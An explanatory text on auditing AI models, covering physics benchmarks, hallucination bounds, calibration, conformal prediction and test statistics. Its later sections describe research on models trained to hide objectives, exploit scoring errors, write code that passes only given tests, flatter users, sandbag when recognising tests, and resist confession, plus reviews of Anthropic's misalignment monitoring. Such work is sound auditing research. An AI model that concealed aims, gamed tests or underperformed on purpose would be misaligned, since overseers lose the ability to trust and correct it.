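In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured 1,280 videos from eight models on 40 tasks. They chose relationships that a program can check without knowing the scale of the picture. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed *v* rises to *v*²/(4*g*) and lands at a distance of *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The height should therefore be a quarter of the distance, whatever the speed.

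The best model, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100. All eight models scored above 93 on water settling to the same level in connected vessels, but averaged 26.61 on a falling object. Visual consistency counts for 15 per cent of the score, and every free-fall video passed that check by scoring at least 80 out of 100. At least 12 of the 26.61 points therefore came from consistency, so the average score for physics alone was at most about 17 out of 100.

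Gao and colleagues also tested their measurements on simple animations that obeyed the specified rules. The animations scored 97.53 on average, so measurement error is unlikely to explain most of the low scores. However, generated videos are harder to measure than clean animations. The benchmark covers only the relationships its designers chose, and a video with the right ratio of height to distance could still be wrong in other ways.

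A model can also make predictions that are each plausible but cannot all be true in the same world. Suppose it predicts that a cube pushed at 1 metre per second will slide 0.25 metres, and that the same cube pushed at 2 metres per second will slide 0.5 metres. With constant friction, the distance grows with the square of the speed, so the cube should slide 1 metre at the higher speed. Each prediction is possible on some surface, but the second requires twice as much friction as the first.

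He, Ding and Yang (2026), in *OneWorld*, measure this problem with the shared-world gap:

(error when one set of physical properties must explain all the predictions) − (error when each prediction can have its own properties).

On a cube-pushing task, their method reduced the gap by 84 per cent, from 0.0225 to 0.0036. The ordinary prediction error fell by only about 2 per cent, so a developer who looked only at that error would barely have noticed the improvement. The test still relies on a simulator whose physical properties the researchers specified.

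For models used with robots, testers can also ask whether predictions respond correctly to actions. *WorldPhy* (2026) tested 13 models on 300 robot tasks and found persistent weaknesses in predicting the effects of contact and support. *KineBench* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the visual quality of a model's predictions does not reliably indicate whether a robot using them will complete its task. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) argues that testers should also change the robot's actions and check that the predicted outcome changes accordingly.

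Other recent results are more encouraging. *Most of the Way There* (2026) describes Dianjing, a system built on a video model with 33 billion weights. Its developers trained only 0.34 per cent of the weights, using about 65 hours of robot video. Dianjing came first on four of the five parts of WorldOracle, a benchmark that compares predictions with what happened when real robots performed the same actions. Testers can make this comparison without knowing the rule. But it covers only the actions and conditions that someone has tried, and within those, a model that has learned a good approximation may do as well as one that has learned the rule.

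## Measuring how often the knowledge is right

Many facts follow no rule that a model could learn. For example, knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help predict a stranger's. A language model can still give a plausible date for the stranger's birthday. Researchers call a plausible but false statement a hallucination. An auditor needs to know how often a model's statements are right, and whether anything in its output distinguishes reliable answers from guesses.

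### Why true text can lead to false statements

Training on text would produce errors even if every document were true. The model learns which statements are likely, but it never sees a false statement marked as false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, relate this to the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. They imagine a test with equal numbers of true statements and random false ones, in which the model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They proved that, apart from corrections that are usually small,

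share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of test statements misclassified.

Suppose that 20 per cent of the birthday statements people make concern someone whose birthday was not in the training data. For these people, the model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, which is set by the 364 wrong dates for each person, so the model rejects the true date along with the false ones. It therefore misclassifies 20 per cent of the true statements, or 10 per cent of the whole test. Doubling this implies that about 20 per cent of the birthdays the model generates should be wrong.

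Examples marked false would help with mistakes that follow a pattern, such as misspellings, but not with a stranger's birthday, because other people's wrong birthdays contain no information about it.

A model can also make errors because it is too simple for the pattern. Language models of the 1980s predicted each word from only the previous two, so they made the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of". The first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind", so a model given both equally often must be wrong at least half the time.

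### Facts that appear only once

We can estimate the share of birthdays missing from a dataset, though we can't count them directly, by using a method based on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a dataset contains ten birthday notices: five for Albert Einstein, three for Marie Curie and one each for two strangers. Two of the ten notices are about people who appear only once, so we estimate that about 20 per cent of future notices will be about people not yet in the dataset.

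Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to set a lower limit on a model's error rate. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". For birthdays, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the singleton rate, the share of examples whose question is answered only once in the data. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model and the training distribution produce answers to which the model gives a probability above the threshold.

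With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20 per cent, the two middle terms subtract 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. If δ is zero, the model must be wrong at least 18.0 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some model with δ = 0 would be wrong at most 20.1 per cent of the time, so this lower limit is nearly exact. With a million examples, the lower limit drops to 7.7 per cent.

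Ordinary training tends to make δ small. If the model produced high-probability answers too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would lower the training error, and training adjusts the model to lower that error.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each fact can be stated in only one way. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that the answer to one question gives no clue to the answer to another. One example of an arbitrary fact, from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), is that *The Shining* came out in 1977. False statements in the training text would probably raise the error rate further.

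### Objections and the option of not answering

The argument covers fewer hallucinations than its conclusion may suggest. Kalai and Vempala point out that it gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or on facts that appear many times in the training data. Most published articles are listed in several places, so invented references need another explanation, such as the model lacking the capacity to store all the real ones.

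The formula is also hard to use for measurement. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship on real models and found that the weight of each term varied greatly with the model and the data. Counting singletons in web text is also difficult, because the same fact can appear in many wordings. Developers also remove duplicates, as Olmo 3's did, so a fact that was on many copied pages may remain on only one. The argument is more useful for identifying risky subjects, such as minor officials' birthdays, than for predicting an error rate.

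Kalai and colleagues' theorem is also compatible with the objection that a program can avoid errors altogether. They give the example of a database and a calculator that answer a fixed set of questions and reply "I don't know" to everything else. In the birthday example, a model that replied "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person would have a δ of about 20 per cent, which reduces the lower limit to zero. Hallucination is therefore a consequence of imitating text closely, and later training can teach a model to abstain.

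Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point and abstaining earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. For *t* = 0.9 the penalty is nine points, so a model that is 80 per cent likely to be right would lose an average of one point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), while one that is 95 per cent likely to be right would gain an average of half a point.

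### Calculating a calibration error

This scoring rule rewards calibration, which is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 30 per cent of the time.

To measure it, an auditor can group a model's answers by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. Here is an example with 100 answers:

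| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0 points |
| 20% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

(0.5 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 10) = 7 percentage points.

Comparing only the averages would hide more than half of this error, because overconfidence in the first group partly cancels underconfidence in the last. The model's average confidence is 67 per cent and its accuracy is 64 per cent, a difference of 3 points.

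A model can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't help anyone pick out the doubtful answers. If the model in the table stated 64 per cent for every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.201, and would score 0.230 if it always stated 64 per cent.

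A model can also have well-calibrated probabilities and still mislead its readers. If it has no information about a person's birthday, it is well calibrated when it gives each date a probability of 1/365. But the text it generates will state one date in an ordinary sentence, with no sign that the other 364 were just as likely.

### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

Users of commercial systems often cannot see these probabilities, so they ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. Tests from 2026 suggest that this stated confidence is informative for some models and tasks and nearly worthless for others.

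*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. Two models scored better than a human tester, but several scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating their true odds of being right. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger model size and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

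*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. An auditor who checks calibration only on easy questions could therefore conclude that a model is too cautious, even though it is overconfident on hard ones, where errors are most likely.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on an unusual task, judging the age of a text's author. For five of them, stated confidence either did not usefully indicate whether an answer was right or was higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed greatly and consistently between models, so stated confidence was more informative about which model was answering than about the answer. This is a single narrow task, but an auditor cannot assume that confidence found reliable on general knowledge will also be reliable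 on an unfamiliar task.

Training after the initial text-prediction stage is one likely cause of poor calibration. Suppose one answer to a question is right 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. In text prediction, a model minimises its average error by giving them those same probabilities, for an error of 0.67. Giving the first answer 99 per cent would raise the error to 1.85, because confident mistakes add heavily to it.

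Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, creates a different incentive. With one point for each right answer, a model that keeps the 60–40 split scores an average of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while one that always gives the first answer averages 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty in an answer that is right only 60 per cent of the time.

Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, which fit this explanation. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This loss may be acceptable, since later training also reduces some hallucinations, such as common misconceptions. Newer models seem to be affected too. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites recent work in which reinforcement learning worsened calibration. It also describes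 attempts to include calibration in the training objective, which may let developers avoid the problem.

### Factual accuracy in late 2026

Testers have begun to score wrong answers and abstentions separately. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software, the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is

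wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The table shows results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
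| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Opus 5.5's hallucination rate of 50 per cent means that it gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not get right. The share of its definite answers that were wrong was lower, at about 21 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Someone relying on an answer would want to know this share, although the test questions are probably harder than those most people ask.

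The ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. In the net score, each wrong answer cancels out a right one. If the penalty were only a quarter of a point, Claude Opus 5.5 would lead Gemini 4 Carbon by about 61 to 57.

A new model can also answer more questions correctly without becoming more reliable. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 answered 65.4 per cent of the questions correctly and Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2 per cent correctly. The hallucination rate rose from 63.6 to 72.6 per cent. The shares of right and wrong answers therefore each rose by about 1.8 percentage points, and the net score did not change.

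Hallucination rates from different sources may not be comparable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI gave a rate of 4.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and changed it to 2 per cent within hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the announcement so that the numbers were its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis's rate for the same model was 50 per cent. An auditor would need to know the questions and the denominator behind each figure before comparing them.

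When a question has several correct items, an answer can be accurate but incomplete. *ListQA* (2026) used 9,045 questions that call for lists and scored the answers with F1, which penalises both missing and wrong items. Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, scored 0.346 out of 1. Another language model marked the answers. Over five rounds of marking, its average scores barely changed, but the scores of 10 to 14 per cent of individual answers varied.

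### Asking the same question again

An auditor without an answer key can ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong.

Semantic entropy turns such disagreement into a number. A program collects several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, then

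semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where the sum covers all the groups. The three birthdays form three groups with a third of the answers each, so the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10. If eight of ten answers agree and the other two share a different meaning, it is 0.50. "3,475 kilometres" and "3,475,000 metres" belong to the same group, so a model that alternates between them has an entropy of zero. Comparing the words alone would wrongly suggest that the model was unsure about the moon's diameter.

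A model's answers can have high entropy without being wrong, because the model may alternate between correct answers, as it could when asked for Ricky Gervais's occupation.

The more serious weakness is that the check measures agreement rather than truth. A model that has learned the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon may repeat it in all ten answers, giving an entropy of zero. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials, so even the most common answer was wrong. The right answer is 1. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse if it trains a model that was split 60–40 between two answers to give the same one every time.

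Kim, Gu and colleagues found such errors when they tested several capable models on school mathematics problems with varying numbers. The models failed systematically rather than randomly on some of the problems. Consistency checks therefore help find guesses, such as invented birthdays, but finding a learned error requires an outside source.

### Reliability on easy questions

Inconsistent answers are themselves a problem for anyone who plans to use a model thousands of times. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in November 2026 in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked 18 models each question repeatedly.

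The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Given several chances, they got every group right at least once, so they had the abilities the questions required. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeats and variants, their average fell to 85.8 per cent, with a range of 80.5 to 92.4 per cent. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was 80.1 percentage points.

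Small error rates add up quickly over repeated use. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89 per cent of the time, and sixteen in a row 61 per cent of the time. But real errors tend to cluster. In this test, 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

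Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it or its original version wrong in four attempts, and they preferred failures that people would find shocking, so the percentages do not estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The difference between the single-try and consistent scores is more informative, since both come from the same questions. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* points to a similar problem in systems that carry out tasks. Over 24 months, their accuracy rose steadily while their overall reliability improved only slightly.

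### Sets of answers with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. Like the conformal test of training membership, it compares a new case with cases whose status is already known. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, and collect *n* questions with known answers that the model has not trained on.
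2. Give each question the score 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. For a new question, include every answer whose score is no higher than *q*.

Suppose α is 20 per cent and the scores for nine questions are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so *q* is the eighth score, 0.70, and the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives Canberra 55 per cent, Sydney 35 per cent and Melbourne 10 per cent as the capital of Australia, the set contains Canberra and Sydney.

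The guarantee is that

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α.

This guarantee holds because the new question is like the nine others, so its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the sorted list. Eight times out of ten, the score is among the lowest eight, and the set then contains the right answer. The model does not have to be calibrated, or even good, but a poor model produces larger sets, which may be too large to be useful.

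The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to each kind of question. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 85 per cent of questions about famous people but 35 per cent of questions about obscure people. If nine-tenths of the questions are about famous people, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 35 = 80 per cent, which meets a guarantee of 80 per cent.

The guarantee fails under distribution shift, when the questions in use differ from those used to set *q*. If users ask about famous and obscure people equally often, coverage in this example falls to 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 35 = 60 per cent, even though the model and the procedure have not changed. The sets may look no different, so an auditor needs right answers for a sample of the new questions to detect the fall. With enough of them, the auditor can calculate a new *q* that restores the guarantee for as long as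 the mix of questions stays the same.

Free text adds another difficulty because there is no fixed list of possible answers. A program can generate candidates by asking the model many times, but if none of them is right, the set won't contain the right answer whatever the value of *q*.

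## What evidence an auditor needs

A hospital is considering an image model that sorts chest X-rays so that radiologists read the urgent ones first. The developer claims the model is safe to use there. An auditor cannot test this claim until someone specifies the patients, the version of the model and how many missed cases are acceptable. A testable claim might be that version 2 of the model, used on adults' X-rays from the hospital's current scanners, misses no more than 2 per cent of collapsed lungs.

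That claim depends on several smaller ones, which need different kinds of evidence.

| Subclaim | Evidence | What the evidence cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the training images suit the task and do not include the test images | Records of where and when the images were taken, and a search for duplicates | What the model learned from the images |
| Features: the model relies on the lungs | Feature attributions, and tests that add or remove suspected shortcuts | That no unsuspected shortcut remains |
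| Rule: the model handles unusual cases correctly | Tests on unusual cases, and changes to its internal features | Which of the rules that fit these tests it has learned |
| Accuracy: it misses at most 2 per cent of collapsed lungs | A test on new images from this hospital, with reliable diagnoses | Its accuracy elsewhere, or after a change of scanner |
| Conditions of use: staff use it as intended | A trial run with the hospital's staff, and a plan for monitoring and updates | How staff will behave once they are used to it |

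The accuracy test bears most directly on the decision. The other evidence helps the auditor judge whether its result will hold for other patients. For example, a model that relies on chest drains could do well on a test set full of treated patients but miss the condition in untreated patients, who most need a quick reading.

Small doubts about the subclaims add up. An auditor who is 95 per cent sure of each of the five subclaims can be only 77 per cent sure that all five are true if they are independent (0.95⁵), and only 75 per cent sure if at most one can be false.

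### Evidence about the training data

Claims about training data are easy to overstate, because evidence that some images influenced a model does not show why they did. Matlin and colleagues, who report no new experiments, separate five questions for developers choosing what to train on next. An auditor can use the same distinctions.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
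| Which data contributed? | Influence estimates for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether the same data would be useful in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | Reading the data and comparing rival explanations | Whether the model depends on the pattern that people noticed |
| Does the pattern predict new results? | Predictions checked against results that played no part in finding the pattern | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
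| Does changing the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and includes side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change would work elsewhere |
| How do the data shape the computation? | A separately tested account linking data, representations and behaviour | Which data to use in future |

Suppose images from one hospital have the highest influence scores for the X-ray model's detection of collapsed lungs. An auditor notices that most of these images show chest drains. But they also came from the same scanner, which could equally explain their scores. The auditor can check whether images from other scanners that show drains also score highly, as they should if drains are the reason.

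Retraining the model without the drain images would test whether they matter. But removing them may also remove the most severe cases, so the model could change as expected even if the explanation is wrong. An auditor can take the questions in any order, and can learn from a retraining experiment before anyone understands the model's internal computation.

Matlin and colleagues also advise reporting the sign, size and order of influence scores separately. If one method gives three images scores of 3, 2 and 1, and another gives them 1, −1 and −3, the rankings are identical. But the first method implies all three images helped the model, while the second implies two of them harmed it.

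### How many tests are enough

Suppose a model makes no mistakes on *n* independent test cases. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.0998 per cent, or about 1 in 1,000. Supporting a limit of 1 in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. This procedure gives a limit below the true failure rate at most 5 per cent of the time, but 95 per cent is not the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below the limit.

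A few failures raise the limit considerably.

| Failures in 3,000 tests | Observed failure rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |

The relevant number of tests is often much smaller than the total. If 5 per cent of 3,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, only 150 test whether the model misses the condition. With no misses among these, the upper limit on the miss rate is 2.0 per cent, just enough to support the claim about this hospital. If only 15 of the 150 patients had no chest drain, the limit for patients without drains is 18 per cent. An auditor concerned about drains would therefore need more X-rays specifically of patients with a collapsed lung and no drain.

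The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 X-rays came from 600 patients, five each, and the model always got a patient's images all right or all wrong, the auditor would really have 600 tests and a limit of 0.5 per cent. For weaker dependence, a common approximation is

effective number of tests = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between results for the same patient. With *m* = 5 and ρ = 0.5, 3,000 images are worth about 1,000 independent tests.

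A passed test is also weaker evidence if the developer has tried many versions of the model. A model with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 test cases without a failure. If a developer tries 20 such models, each on a separate set of 3,000 cases, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. An auditor should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested, and keep the final test images private.

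### Moving to a new hospital

These limits apply only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose the model fails on 0.02 per cent of images from one type of scanner and 5 per cent of images from another, and all 3,000 test images came from the first type. The model has a 55 per cent chance of passing them all. At a hospital where a fifth of the images come from the second type, its failure rate would be

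0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 5 ≈ 1 per cent,

ten times the limit that the tests seemed to establish. More images from the first scanner would not reveal the problem.

Even if the model is equally good at both hospitals, a different mix of patients can change how useful its warnings are. Suppose it detects 90 per cent of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other X-rays. If 10 per cent of patients have the condition, two-thirds of its warnings are right. If 1 per cent have it, only 15 per cent are right, and radiologists may start to ignore them.

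Developers can prepare for such differences by testing on hospitals that supplied none of the training images. However, each hospital counts as roughly one test of whether the model will work at the next, no matter how many X-rays it supplies. If a model performs acceptably at five randomly chosen hospitals, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of hospitals where it would fail is still 45 per cent. Getting that limit below 5 per cent would take 59 hospitals without a failure. Few developers could arrange this, so a local test is usually better evidence. The hospital can run the model on its own X-rays without showing anyone the results, then compare them with the radiologists' diagnoses.

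### Monitoring a model in use

A local test covers only the period when the hospital ran it. The hospital may later buy a scanner or admit different patients, and the developer may update the model. Monitoring can track changes in the inputs, outputs or error rate.

An auditor can quickly detect changes in a model's inputs and outputs because doing so doesn't require diagnoses. If a model normally flags 6 per cent of X-rays and suddenly flags 12 per cent, something has probably changed. But the cause may be a real rise in disease, and the error rate can also rise while the share of flagged images stays the same.

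To measure the error rate, radiologists have to check a random sample that includes X-rays the model did not flag. If they check only the flagged ones, they can find false alarms but not missed cases. Suppose the model has started to miss a collapsed lung in 1 per cent of the X-rays it does not flag. A random sample of 300 unflagged X-rays has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missed case, so checking 20 a day would probably reveal the problem within 15 days. Radiologists should read the sample without seeing the model's answer, which might influence theirs.

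The hospital should also decide beforehand what error rate would make it stop using the model, and record which version analysed each image. Without the version number, it can't tell whether an update caused a rise in errors. A new version needs its own accuracy test, because the 3,000 tests were run on an earlier version.

### Planting behaviour for auditors to find

More tests may not help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic raised this concern in its 2026 risk report. A model that recognised a test might deliberately perform badly to appear less dangerous. An auditor therefore needs to know roughly how often the available tools would find hidden behaviour. Researchers can measure this by training a model to have a particular hidden behaviour, then checking whether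 auditors who have not been told what it is can find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then competed in an auditing game to discover the objective, and three succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions. This is consistent with the idea that deeper access helps, but four teams are too few to measure the benefit. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result also doesn't show how much each contributed.

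Human teams are hard to recruit and cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent investigated 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

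To plant each of the 14 behaviours, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

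| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent rarely used them well. For instance, in two-thirds of the investigations where the agent could have the model continue raw text, it never did so.

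Tools that examined or changed the model's activations did less well. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models given the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Encouraging honesty made some models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

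Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the agent misread it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the tests it was given. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. On another model, which was biased against AI regulation, the same tool raised the number of successful investigations from 1 to 8 out of 16. Three other tools raised it to 14 or 15.

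How the researchers had trained the models mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of investigations of the easiest group and 22.2 per cent of the hardest. An auditor does not know which group a real model resembles. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a certain hidden behaviour, and the tools never raise false alarms. If the tools would find the behaviour 58 per cent of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers that chance to

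0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5 per cent.

If an audit would find a behaviour 22.2 per cent of the time, finding nothing only lowers the chance that the behaviour is present to 8 per cent. In practice, the tools also raise false alarms. The benchmark does not measure how often, because it counted an investigation with one right guess and nine wrong ones as a success. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to detect than ones that emerge gradually from ordinary training.

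*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) describes how training a few of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers can bring out a hidden behaviour, even when the auditor does not know what triggers it. Nobody has yet compared this with other auditing methods.

An auditor could test tools for X-ray models in the same way. A colleague might add a faint mark to most of the diseased training images, train a copy of the model, and ask the auditor to find the shortcut without knowing what it is. The auditor should also examine copies without a planted shortcut, to measure false alarms. Even if the auditor found ten out of ten planted shortcuts, the upper limit on the share of similar shortcuts they would miss would still be 26 per cent.

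### What different levels of access allow

Some of these tests require only the ability to use a model, while others require the developer's cooperation.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Measure accuracy on new cases and change the inputs | Looking for behaviour that rarely appears |
| Raw text and output probabilities | Use the best tools in *AuditBench* and measure calibration | Finding out how the model computes an answer |
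| Weights | Examine and change activations, and fine-tune copies | Finding out where the model learned something |
| Training data and checkpoints | Search for test cases, estimate influence and retrain small models | Retraining the full model, because of the cost |
| Staff and internal records | Learn about failed tests, past incidents and how monitoring works | Publishing enough for others to check the findings |

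Deeper access does not guarantee a better audit. The best tools in *AuditBench* needed no access to the weights, though they needed more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window gives. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which teams without access to the weights could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming. The hospital can run its accuracy test with only ordinary use of the model, but it needs the developer's records to check that its test images were not in the training data.

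### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk of catastrophic harm from its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, then reviewed two parts of it with different levels of access.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, into eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed. The report gives four arguments for the second claim, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the actual training process and tests of the models' behaviour. Each supports only the weaker conclusion that such misalignment is unlikely or somewhat unlikely.

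Combining several moderate arguments into a stronger one is reasonable if they would not all fail for the same reason. But a model that could hide its aims might mislead researchers both in the behavioural tests and in their experience with its predecessors. The section lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment of this argument in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication check.

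Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. An argument from limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable, so the assessment gives little assurance about later ones.

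The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, even if everything in that version was accurate.

METR had much more access for its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

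Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's accompanying report on the pace of research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the details would reveal commercial secrets and help others speed up. Outsiders must therefore rely partly on METR's judgement, so METR's independence is important.

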